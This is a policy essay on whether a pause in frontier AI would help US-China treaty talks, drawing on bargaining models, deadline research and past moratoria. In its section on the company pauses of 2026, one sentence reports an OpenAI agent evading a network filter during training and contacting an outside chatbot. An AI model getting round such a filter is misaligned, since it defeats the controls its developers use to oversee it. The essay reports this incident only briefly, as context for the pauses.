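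China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. Alongside his call for a slower pace, Amodei had supported tighter restrictions on chips going to China and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". An offer of restraint that comes with new restrictions on Chinese companies is unlikely to change their minds.

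IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify limits on AI. This work could begin without a pause. If one country later paused, the other could match it more easily, because each government could check whether the other had stopped.

### Public attention and time

Alberto thinks the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, brought AI safety into the mainstream, and that a series of hacks made the problem feel real. A pause might lead to fewer such incidents, and voters might lose interest. People losing money because of the pause would stay engaged, so the remaining political pressure could come mostly from its opponents. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected a culture war over when to lift one, which would keep the public interested but make compromise harder. Nobody has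 good evidence on which of these would happen.

Some opposition to AI would probably outlast a pause because it has little to do with catastrophe. The Brussels Times reports that roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, and that many blame them for higher electricity bills. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion. These voters may support limits on AI, but they would not necessarily care whether China accepted the same ones.

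The clearest benefit of a pause for negotiators is time. The United States and China met in Woodside, California, in 2023 for their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. They took about a year to reach an understanding on nuclear weapons, and that understanding required no inspections. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres would presumably take longer, and Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away.

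### How the effects differ between kinds of pause

| Kind of pause | Fear of the next models | Who bears the cost | Hopes of winning | Evidence of a way out | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's voluntary halt | Falls little, because other companies continue | The company | Competitors' hopes rise | Little that Beijing could return | Very little |
| One state's halt | Falls at first, then shifts to the rival's models | The state that halts, and its companies | Fall in the state that halts and rise in the other | Strong if the rival joins, weak if it does not | Some, until the rival catches up |
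| Parallel restraint | Falls while each side believes the other | Both sides | Change little if both really slow down | Grows each time a side returns a step | More, but either side can end it |
| Agreed temporary freeze | Falls on both sides | Both sides | Depend on what each expects after the freeze | Strong, because the parties have already reached one agreement | Until the freeze ends |
| Verified halt of indefinite length | Falls most | Both sides | Low while inspections work | No longer needed to start talks | As long as the halt lasts |

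A halt by one company hardly changes the pressure on governments to negotiate. One state halting changes it more, but the direction depends heavily on which state stops. The United States would have even more reason to think it was winning if China stopped alone. If the United States was the one to stop, it would lose some of its hope of winning but might encourage China to wait.

Parallel restraint does the most to show each government that the other would cooperate, provided each can see what the other is doing. An agreed freeze gives negotiators more dependable time. It is also the most likely of the five to leave both governments comfortable with a temporary arrangement, particularly if they give up little and expect to renew it.

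### The chance of signing and the chance of running out of time

Each month that a race continues, the governments might sign a treaty, or they might lose the chance to, for example because one country wins or because systems arrive that no treaty could control. The monthly chance of signing is *s*, and the monthly chance of losing the opportunity is *c*. The figures here are again invented.

Suppose that *s* is 2% and *c* is 4% during a race. Out of 1,000 such races, 20 end in a treaty in the first month, 40 lose the opportunity and 940 continue. The same percentages apply to the remaining 940 in the second month. Every month, one-third of the races that end do so with a treaty, so one-third of all the races eventually produce one. In general, the eventual chance of a treaty is *s*/(*s* + *c*), which here is 0.02/0.06, or 33%.

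Suppose that a pause with no end date halves *s* to 1%, because the governments are less afraid, and cuts *c* to 1%, because the technology has stopped advancing. The chance of an eventual treaty rises to 0.01/0.02, or 50%. But the chance of a treaty within the first year falls from about 17% in the race, ⅓ × (1 − 0.94^12), to about 11% during the pause, ½ × (1 − 0.98^12).

| | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 50 months | Eventually |
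|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | 17% | 26% | 32% | 33% |
| Pause with no end date | 11% | 19% | 32% | 50% |
| Twelve-month pause, then race | 11% | 24% | 34% | 37% |
| Pause that removes most of the pressure | 5% | 9% | 14% | 20% |

A treaty does not become more likely under the pause with no end date than under the race until about month 50. Someone who judged the pause after three years would conclude that it had made a treaty less likely, although it would eventually make one much more likely.

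In the last row, the pause cuts *s* to 0.5% but *c* only to 2%, so the eventual chance of a treaty is 0.005/0.025, or 20%. A pause with no end date makes an eventual treaty more likely if it reduces *c* by a larger proportion than *s*, for example by halving *s* and cutting *c* to a quarter.

A twelve-month pause has a small effect because about 78% of cases reach its end with the question still open, and those cases then face the same race as before. If officials used the year to prepare inspections, and this raised *s* from 2% to 3% afterwards, the eventual chance would be 44% instead of 37%. A pause helps negotiators more if they use it for work that remains useful afterwards.

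In the model, a weak treaty counts the same as a strong one and the chances stay constant. The model also measures only the chance of a treaty. Even the pause in the last row halves the monthly chance of losing the opportunity, and some ways of losing it are disasters, so that pause might be worth having even though it makes a treaty less likely.

### The case for more time

In the AI Futures Project's plan, Kokotajlo and five co-authors propose that AI companies approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. They would require the companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", Axios reports, so that outsiders could check their work. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause, but it would let companies keep making slow progress. If this openness worked, it would address Bessent's objection by letting each government see whether the other had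 slowed down.

Kokotajlo recommends the plan even though he thinks its audience will probably not listen. This is reasonable under Zartman's theory, because a workable proposal usually exists long before the parties take it up.

David Manheim, who argued for a treaty in the 2023 debate, considered a simple pause of fixed length useless and damaging. He wanted governments to forbid potentially dangerous systems until each one had passed a safety review, much as they require builders to submit plans before starting work. He thought negotiations should begin before everyone was convinced of the danger, because they take time and because it is easier to abandon a treaty than to draft one in a panic. A supporter of ripeness theory would doubt that governments will take this advice, since leaders tend to recognise a stalemate late.

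Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now wants a slower pace because researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He expects "progress will still seem fast", so his proposal would probably do little to ease governments' fears. It would also give negotiators less time than a full halt. In terms of the model, it would change both *s* and *c* only slightly.

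### The case against a pause

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would stop researchers from testing safety methods on stronger models and move work to less careful countries or illegal laboratories. She also expected hardware to keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. At the rate she used, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy sixteen times as much after ten years but only about 1.3 times as much after one.

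Better algorithms would add to this. Matthew Barnett, another critic in the same debate, cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months. If frontier AI improved at that rate and research continued during the model's twelve-month pause, a company could get about 3.3 times as much from the same money by the end. If the resulting surge raised *c* above about 5% once racing resumed, an eventual treaty would be less likely than if nobody had paused.

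Barnett was mainly concerned about a pause that lasted for decades. He compared AI with tax havens, which survive because a country can gain by offering low taxes while others keep theirs high. As training became cheaper, more countries and companies would be able to afford to break a pause, and he thought only a global police state could stop them. The treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026 rely on less intrusive inspections, but falling costs are a problem for them too. If *c* rose from 1% back to 4% after three years while *s* stayed at 1%, the eventual chance of a treaty would fall from 50% to about 36%.

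About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to waiting because superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. If *x* is the chance that it does, launching it lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

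That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence lengthened the average remaining life only to 60 years, launching it would be worth the risk only if *x* was below one-third. Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Someone who also counted the loss of future generations would accept much less risk.

When Bostrom allows for safety research, waiting often becomes worthwhile, typically for no more than a few years. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. Officials would be most frightened just before the pause and so perhaps readiest to negotiate. But this plan would suit engineers better than diplomats, who would have little time to write a treaty unless they had prepared it earlier. A government that had just reached the capability first might also see no reason to sign.

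Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. For instance, pausing too early could convince people that pauses are pointless and make them less willing to try one when it would help.

These authors disagree mostly about how hard it will be to make AI safe and how much the world would lose by waiting, and none of them was testing ripeness theory. A reader could agree with Bostrom about the losses from waiting and still think a pause would help negotiators, or share Kokotajlo's fears and still worry that a pause would make governments complacent.

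### The company pauses of August and September 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and other work in which the models used tools, until it had better safeguards.

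These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work when it finds its own systems alarming, without waiting for competitors to stop too. The United States and China still agreed on their incident channel in late September, so the pauses did not prevent modest diplomacy.

We cannot tell from the two companies' pauses whether a national or joint pause would help or hinder a treaty. The companies stopped to repair their safeguards and asked nothing of China, so Beijing had no offer to respond to. Alberto reports that Trump answered Amodei's call for a slower pace by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The summer's incidents both led the companies to pause and gave governments a new reason to talk, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the pauses from those of the incidents.

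They were also too small to test the argument about time. In the model, even if every company in the world had stopped for two weeks and this had cut *c* from 4% to 1% a month, the chance of losing the opportunity would have fallen by only about 1.5 percentage points. Other companies kept training, so the actual effect was probably much smaller.

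## Do deadlines help negotiators reach agreement?

In the model of the race and the pause, a treaty had the same chance of being reached in every month. Real negotiators often agree, or fail to agree, just before time runs out, a pattern called the deadline effect. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last thirty days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. If talks on an AI treaty followed this pattern, most of the chance of a treaty might fall in the last few weeks before a fixed date.

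### Why bargainers wait

Suppose that two companies, A and B, have ten days to divide 100 units of profit from a joint project. On each day, each company either concedes or holds out for a larger share. Waiting costs nothing, but if they have no agreement after the tenth day, both get nothing. A's payoff comes first:

| | B concedes | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A concedes | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A holds out | 70, 30 | No agreement that day |

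On the tenth day this is a game of chicken. If the companies behave alike, each has a 60% chance of conceding. Conceding is then worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 on average, and holding out is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42, so neither company can gain by changing its behaviour. Both hold out in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases.

On the ninth day, if B holds out, A would get only 30 by conceding, while waiting for the tenth day is worth 42. If B concedes, A gets 50 by conceding too and 70 by holding out. A therefore does better by holding out whatever B does, and the same is true of B and of every earlier day. Neither side concedes for the first nine days. On the tenth, 84% of such pairs agree and 16% fail.

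If each company loses 30 units when the ninth day ends without an agreement, waiting is worth only 12 (42 − 30), so a company that expects its rival to hold out would rather concede. Each company then has about a 47% chance of conceding on the ninth day, about 72% of pairs agree that day, and only about 4% never agree. A deadline by itself gives bargainers a reason to concede on the last day, while a cost of waiting gives them a reason to concede earlier, so negotiators who are comfortable waiting may do little until the deadline is close.

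Bargainers also wait because holding out makes them look strong. A strong company, one that can manage without the deal, loses little by waiting, while a company that needs the deal is more likely to give in. Suppose half of all companies are strong and always hold out, and the rest have a 50% chance of holding out on any given day. The chance that a company is strong is then 67% after it holds out for one day and 80% after two, which gives its rival more reason to lower its demands. Weak companies can profit by imitating strong ones, so both kinds may hold out for longer than they otherwise would.

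### Deadlines in the laboratory

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied pairs of people who bargained anonymously by computer for several minutes over their chances of winning a prize. Roughly four in ten agreements came in the last thirty seconds, and about half of those came in the last five seconds. According to Gneezy and co-authors, changing the rules and prizes affected this clustering much less than it affected other results.

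In 2014 and 2015, researchers at Bilkent University in Turkey tested how having less time affects bargaining. Working in pairs, 360 students played department heads dividing a salary budget. The student who had done better in a quiz could point to an earlier two-to-one split, while the other could argue for equal shares. Pairs that did not agree in time earned nothing from the bargaining.

Four of 89 pairs of students failed to agree when they had ten minutes to bargain, compared with 22 of 70 (31%) when they had ninety seconds and 38% when they had forty-five seconds. Pairs with ninety seconds still had time to exchange about five offers on average. But they opened just as far apart as pairs with ten minutes, and those who agreed had made similar concessions. The better performer in each pair got about 60% of the budget under both of these deadlines. Among the pairs that agreed, 73% of those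 with ninety seconds did so in the last tenth of their time, compared with 41% of those with ten minutes.

This seems to contradict *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which combined earlier experiments and found that time pressure made negotiators concede more and agree more often. The findings may differ because the 1998 paper combined different forms of time pressure. As in the example of the two companies, a cost of delay can encourage early concessions, while a short deadline may only leave less time for them. Time pressure also affected negotiators' strategy less when the negotiation was complex, and its effects were generally weaker when the opponent was inflexible. Both conditions are likely in talks on an AI treaty.

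Experience may also help negotiators cope with deadlines. *Bargaining under Time Pressure in an Experimental Ultimatum Game* (Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauss, 2003) found that people rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure and 20% without it, but the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly. Professional diplomats may therefore handle a deadline better than students who bargain once, although few of them have negotiated limits on AI.

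Negotiators also misjudge whom a deadline hurts. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, found that people with a deadline expected it to weaken them, so they wanted to hide it. But if one side has to leave at noon, its opponent cannot get a deal after noon either, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to hurry. If the deadline stays secret, only the side that knows about it makes quick concessions.

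Gino and Moore (2008), in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, reached a similar conclusion, including for negotiators with poor alternatives to a deal. Moore said in 2024 that Gino had collected and analysed the study's data. Because other researchers have questioned the data in some of her other work, this study adds little support until someone replicates it.

Trump's departure from office in about two years is a deadline of this sort, and everyone knows about it. It puts pressure on Beijing only if Chinese officials think his successor will offer them less, since otherwise they can wait.

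### The last offer and what follows it

A bargainer can gain a lot by making the last offer, because the other side has to accept it or go without a deal. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (1993), Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove model two sides that both want to make the last offer but don't know exactly how long an offer will take to arrive. They say nothing at first, then make and reject offers, and reach any agreement near the deadline. Sometimes an offer arrives too late and they miss the deadline, although both would have preferred a deal.

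What each side would get after the deadline determines how much it has to concede. Suppose that an agreement is worth *V* in total and that A and B would get *a* and *b* without one. If A makes the last offer, it has to give B only *b* and can keep *V* − *b*. If B makes it, A gets *a*. When each is equally likely to make the last offer, A's expected share is

(*V* + *a* − *b*) / 2.

If *V* is 100 and both sides would get nothing without a deal, each expects 50. If A would get 20 without a deal and B would still get nothing, A expects 60 and B expects 40, although both face the same deadline. A negotiator can therefore gain either by improving what its own side would get if the deadline passed without a deal or by worsening what the other side would get.

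A deadline may have helped end the Iran hostage crisis. Ronald Reagan was due to become president on 20 January 1981, and Iran had reason to expect worse terms from him than from Jimmy Carter. Carter wanted to free the hostages before he left office. The two governments reached an agreement on 19 January, and Iran released the hostages the next day, minutes after Reagan's inauguration.

People exploit a last offer less ruthlessly than the formula assumes. Gneezy and her co-authors gave pairs 25 tokens to divide. One player, the proposer, made offers to the other, the responder. After each rejection, the proposer had to either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, leaving both players with nothing. Without a deadline, a purely selfish proposer would have to keep raising the offer until it reached 24 tokens, but with a deadline, the same proposer could wait until the last second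 and offer one.

| Time limit | Responder's share predicted for selfish players | Average share in agreements | Games without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 1 | 11.5 | 20% |
| One minute | 1 | 10.5 | 22% |

The deadline helped the proposers, as the theory predicts, but by only two or three tokens. Many people reject an offer they consider insulting, even if they lose money. More games also ended without an agreement when there was a deadline. A government that planned to offer its rival a take-it-or-leave-it treaty at the last minute could therefore end up with no treaty.

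*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, a 2013 article by William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz, examines a case in which one side does not know how much the other wants a deal. A seller gradually lowers the price, and the buyers who want the product most accept early. The rest wait for a lower price until the deadline, when many of them accept at once. If the consequences of having no deal are worse, more buyers and sellers reach agreement, but a larger proportion of them do so at the last moment.

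Optimism can delay agreement even when neither side knows anything the other doesn't. *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* (Yildiz, 2004) considers bargainers who each overestimate their bargaining power. Suppose both think they have a 70% chance of making the last offer and keeping all 100 units. Each expects 70 units from waiting, and no division of 100 gives them both that much, so they wait until the deadline, when they learn who makes the last offer.

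Yildiz finds that this effect disappears if the deadline falls at a random time and the parties can make offers very often. At any moment the talks will probably last long enough for the other side to reply, so no single offer works as an ultimatum. Nobody knows when AI systems that no treaty could control might arrive, if they ever do. Zartman thinks an approaching catastrophe can work as a deadline, but without a known date there may be no final week in which governments rush to agree.

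### Peace talks with and without time pressure

Mediators often set deadlines to move stalled negotiations forward. In *Time to Agree*, Pinfari (2010) compared 68 negotiation episodes in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each case from 0 to 1 on features such as "high time pressure" and "durable agreement" and looks for combinations that regularly occur together. His measure of time pressure covered both artificial and practical deadlines.

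In the negotiations Pinfari studied, high time pressure sometimes went with broad agreements and sometimes with limited ones. Low time pressure, or none, consistently went with agreements that lasted longer. This was also true of complex negotiations, judged by the number of issues, how complicated each side's decision-making was, and cultural differences between the parties. Psychological experiments suggest this may be because people short of time are worse at dealing with complex problems and with groups unlike their own.

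Extra time can help negotiators, as it did in Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea where a rebellion began in 1988. New Zealand, which hosted talks in 1997, avoided setting deadlines. This gave the island's factions time to agree among themselves first, which made it less likely that some would later reject what others had signed. They reached a truce that year and a peace agreement in 2001. American and Chinese officials would likewise have to reach agreement at home, with companies, armed forces and, in Washington, the Senate.

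Pinfari also compared the 1995 talks on Bosnia at Dayton, Ohio, which succeeded, with the Israeli-Palestinian talks at Camp David in 2000, which failed. In both, American mediators kept the delegations together at one site, kept reporters away and applied extreme pressure in the last days. He concluded that time pressure helps in such talks only when mediators use it to resolve a narrow deadlock. The last dispute at Dayton was over the town of Brčko, and the parties left it to an arbitrator. Jerusalem, refugees and borders were all still unresolved at Camp David.

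Mediators may set deadlines mainly when talks are going badly, in which case the agreements would have been fragile even without a deadline. Pinfari scored his cases for conflict intensity and for a hurting stalemate, but controlling for everything a mediator knows is hard. His findings are still a good reason not to set a single short deadline for an entire AI treaty, which would have to cover thresholds, inspections, trade secrets and what happens to existing models. A deadline for resolving one of these issues would be more promising, once officials had narrowed the choices to two or three.

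### Deadlines that move

A deadline puts less pressure on the parties if they expect to extend it easily. If the two companies from the first example are sure they can get an eleventh day, both wait on the tenth, as they did on earlier days. If they think there is an even chance of an extra day, each has only about a 31% chance of conceding on the tenth, instead of 60%. Neither concedes in nearly half of cases, and half of those pairs get no extra day. Altogether, about 28% of pairs fail to agree, compared with 16% under a firm deadline or a certain extension. Doubt about whether a deadline is real can therefore cause more negotiations to fail than openly postponing it.

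The talks on Iran's nuclear programme had many deadlines. In November 2013, Iran and six other countries, including the United States and China, signed an interim agreement under which Iran limited its uranium enrichment and received some relief from sanctions. The terms took effect in January 2014 for six months, and the parties aimed to conclude a full agreement by 20 July.

They missed that date and set a new deadline of 24 November. They missed that too and moved the deadline to 30 June 2015, with an outline due by the end of March. They announced the outline on 2 April. At the end of June they extended the talks by a week, then by a few days at a time, and concluded the agreement on 14 July.

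Both sides could extend the deadlines with little loss because the interim terms stayed in force. Iran received about $700 million a month of its frozen money, while its opponents kept the limits on enrichment and most of the sanctions. Neither side therefore had to choose between an agreement and a crisis when a deadline expired.

Missing one deadline did have a consequence. Under an American law passed that May, Congress would have thirty days to review an agreement received by 9 July, and sixty if it came later. The negotiators missed this deadline too. Both governments evidently preferred a longer review in Congress to conceding the points still in dispute.

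The deadlines helped somewhat, since the outline came two days after its due date and the final agreement two weeks after the June deadline. They probably made officials concentrate and bring difficult questions to their ministers. But the negotiators also needed the extra months to finish about 150 pages of text, with detailed limits and inspections. If they had rushed to sign in July 2014, the agreement would probably have been much vaguer. The detail did not make the final agreement last, however, since Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

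These talks are also a fairly close precedent for negotiating during a pause. The interim agreement froze much of the dangerous activity, and the parties still went on to reach a full agreement. But the interim agreement relieved only a small part of the pressure on Iran. Most sanctions remained, and the price of oil, Iran's main export, roughly halved in the second half of 2014. An AI pause that left both governments comfortable would lack that pressure.

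### Quick agreements, breakdowns and thin texts

The most successful deadlines tend to come late in the talks. George Mitchell, the former American senator who chaired the Northern Ireland negotiations, let them run for almost two years before setting a deadline of midnight on 9 April 1998. The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement the next afternoon. They already knew the main terms and one another's limits, so they needed a reason to stop bargaining more than new ideas. But they left the disarmament of paramilitary groups vague, and disputes over it later helped bring down the power-sharing government more than once.

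A deadline may not produce agreement even when the penalty for missing it is painful. In 2011 the US Congress gave a bipartisan committee until 23 November to agree on reducing the deficit. If it failed, automatic cuts of about $1.2 trillion over ten years would hit programmes that each party wanted to protect. The committee still failed. The cuts would not start until 2013, so both parties could hope to change them before then, and each preferred the cuts to the other's terms. In *Racing the clock*, Farber (2017) finds that deadlines in lawmaking, including international negotiations, often speed up decisions only modestly. They can also make decisions worse and, when missing the deadline would be disastrous, encourage brinkmanship.

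Third, negotiators may meet the deadline by leaving out whatever they cannot agree on. Governments had given themselves until December 2009 to conclude a new climate agreement in Copenhagen. Most of the important questions were still open when leaders arrived in the last days, and a small group of leaders wrote an accord of about three pages, with blank tables for countries' pledges. The full conference "took note" of the accord but did not adopt it.

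Washington and Beijing have announced most of their AI measures around summits, which put similar pressure on officials to have something ready. That may be one reason the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI are so vague. Officials can agree on a principle in the week before a summit, but rules for inspecting a data centre would probably take months.

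## Should an AI moratorium carry an end date?

A summit puts officials under a deadline for a few weeks. If governments had already adopted a moratorium on frontier AI, its end date would give them a deadline for agreeing on what should replace it. The moratorium could set that date through a sunset clause, a legal provision that ends a measure on a given date unless the parties renew it.

An end date puts pressure only on a government that dislikes what happens after it. A government that prefers what follows to the treaty on offer has a reason to stall. The terms for ending a moratorium therefore largely determine which governments will stall, and there are at least four ways to write them.

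| How the moratorium ends | What happens if talks fail | Who gains from that, and so has reason to stall |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Companies resume development | The side that expects to win a renewed race |
| It renews automatically unless a party objects | The pause continues until somebody objects | Both sides, if both are comfortable with the pause |
| When a condition is met, such as proof of safety | The pause continues until somebody certifies the condition | The side that wants the pause to last |
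| Never, unless the parties change or leave the agreement | The pause continues | The side that wants the pause to last |

### Fixed dates and automatic renewal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the companies to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The letter had no terms for review or withdrawal, and no leading company stopped. Six months was a minimum, but a company that opposed the pause could reasonably have treated it as a short wait.

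Finke proposes a freeze with a much longer fixed term of five years. The parties would have to agree on any extension and on the conditions for raising the cap on training, so a government that wanted to race again could refuse both and wait for the freeze to end.

Finke likes fixed dates because everyone can tell when they have arrived and many treaties have had them, but sees two drawbacks. Companies confident that the moratorium would expire could spend its last years preparing for a surge in development, and lobbyists would know when to concentrate their efforts. Governments can also extend an agreement instead of negotiating a new one. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended in 2021 by the maximum of five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a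 replacement.

Under automatic renewal, a government that wants to race can still end the pause, but it has to object openly and take the blame. The naval treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in 1922 worked roughly this way. It limited battleships until the end of 1936 and would have continued after that unless a signatory gave two years' notice. Japan, which resented being held to three-fifths of the American tonnage, gave notice in December 1934. This led the five powers to meet in London a year later to negotiate a replacement, but Japan, which wanted the talks to succeed less than any of the others did, walked out within weeks.

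### Conditions, and no end at all

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. The statement sets no duration or review date and does not specify who would judge whether the two conditions had been met. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, governments could disagree about whether that was a broad consensus.

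Making the end of a moratorium depend on a condition gives people who want to resume development a reason to fund safety research. It also gives them a reason to meet the condition's wording but not its purpose, and gives people who want the pause to last a reason to keep raising the standard. Finke expects both. If the condition were a long period without serious AI incidents, for example, an opponent of resuming could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts could decide when to end the moratorium instead, but governments might not accept its view of the risks and might refuse to sign an agreement that gave it that power. None of the treaties Finke surveyed defines circumstances in which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose, so negotiators would have few models to copy.

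In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would have unlimited duration. Its drafters suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as several years of success in solving AI alignment problems, but the articles on duration and withdrawal don't include them. They argue that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders could always end a longer one early.

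MIRI's draft agreement provides for a review conference every three years. Amendments require consensus in an Executive Council that would begin with only the United States and China, so either country could block any loosening of the moratorium. The reviews would require the parties to meet, but would impose no penalty if they failed to agree.

The withdrawal clause is therefore the closest thing the treaty has to an end date. A country may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months it must give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, other countries may sabotage or attack the project. If enforced, these terms would remove most of what a government could gain by leaving, but a great power that thought its supreme interests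 were in danger would probably keep its chips and dare the others to act.

Finke's four-month notice period has almost the opposite purpose. It is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to let signatories restart in time if a country outside the agreement begins to catch up. A government planning to race could invoke the same clause, so whether the five-year term held would depend on how the parties interpreted "extraordinary events".

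| Proposal | Duration | Review | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | At least six months | None | No terms |
| Statement of October 2025 | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | No procedure | No terms |
| MIRI's draft | Unlimited | Conference every three years | Twelve months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters |
| Finke | Five years, and two more if the parties agree | A new body drafts conditions for easing | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

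### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when they began to negotiate a ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year at a time if the talks made progress. When the first year ended without a treaty, he extended the suspension to the end of 1959. He then announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first.

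From then on the moratorium had no end date and no legal force. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. It must have started preparing while the talks were still going on.

Neither end date in 1959 produced an agreement, and the negotiators were still arguing about inspections when the moratorium collapsed. The three governments signed a treaty in August 1963, when they were free to test and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened them. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal. The timing fits Zartman's view that a narrowly avoided catastrophe can push parties to settle, although years of talks had also shown the governments which parts of a ban they could agree on.

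### The American cutoff of 1996

A 1992 US law suspended American nuclear tests for nine months, then allowed a small number, mostly for safety, until 30 September 1996, and banned them after that unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the suspension and never used the allowance. Unlike Eisenhower's moratorium, the law set an end date for permission to test, which gave American officials a reason to bind other countries by the same date.

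Negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in January 1994. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and governments began to sign it two weeks later, six days before the American cutoff. Of the moratoria considered here, this is the clearest case of talks finishing on time.

The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, like the American law, created a deadline. It had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make it permanent, and in return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to finish the test ban by 1996. For most governments this bargain was probably a better reason to hurry than an act of Congress. The approaching expiry had given the countries without nuclear weapons leverage, but they gave it up by making the treaty permanent, so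 they no longer had it when the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999.

The deadline also had drawbacks. France and China carried out further tests in 1995 and 1996, before the ban could prevent them, much as AI companies might rush to finish large training runs before a pause. To finish on time, the negotiators also kept a rule that 44 named countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect, although India, one of the 44, had already refused to sign. The treaty has never taken effect.

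### Two years to write rules for seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in international waters, where nobody has yet mined commercially. *Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining* (2022) describes how the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a treaty provision in June 2021 that gave the Authority until July 2023 to finish its mining rules. If the Authority missed the deadline, it would have to accept applications under whatever rules existed by then. The threat was meant to hurry governments that were in no rush for mining to begin.

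The Authority missed the date. According to Mining Weekly's *Deep-sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations*, Nauru's delegate complained that the compromise that followed was vague and set no firm deadline. The Authority's council did not have a single text of all the draft rules to work from until March 2024, eight months after the missed date. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) shows that delegates were still negotiating over the third version.

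Missing the deadline did very little harm to the opponents of mining. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company has applied to the Authority for permission to mine, so the Authority has not had to act on the threat. As long as the rules remain unfinished, there is in practice no mining, which gives the 46 countries that now want a moratorium or a pause more reason to take their time than to compromise.

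The Metals Company, which Nauru sponsors, wanted to mine and turned instead to the United States. The United States has not joined the treaty behind the Authority and offers mining permits under its own law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December. If an AI moratorium dragged on without a treaty, a country outside the moratorium could similarly invite impatient companies to move there.

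### Eleven renewals at the World Trade Organization

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. Ambey (2026), in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*, counts eleven renewals of this moratorium in 27 years, usually for two years each. The moratorium had already lapsed once, from 1999 to 2001, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *MC14 a failure to reach consensus*.

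The deadlines produced renewals but no settlement. After 28 years, members still disagree about what counts as an electronic transmission. They could put the question off at every conference because renewing the moratorium was easier than answering it.

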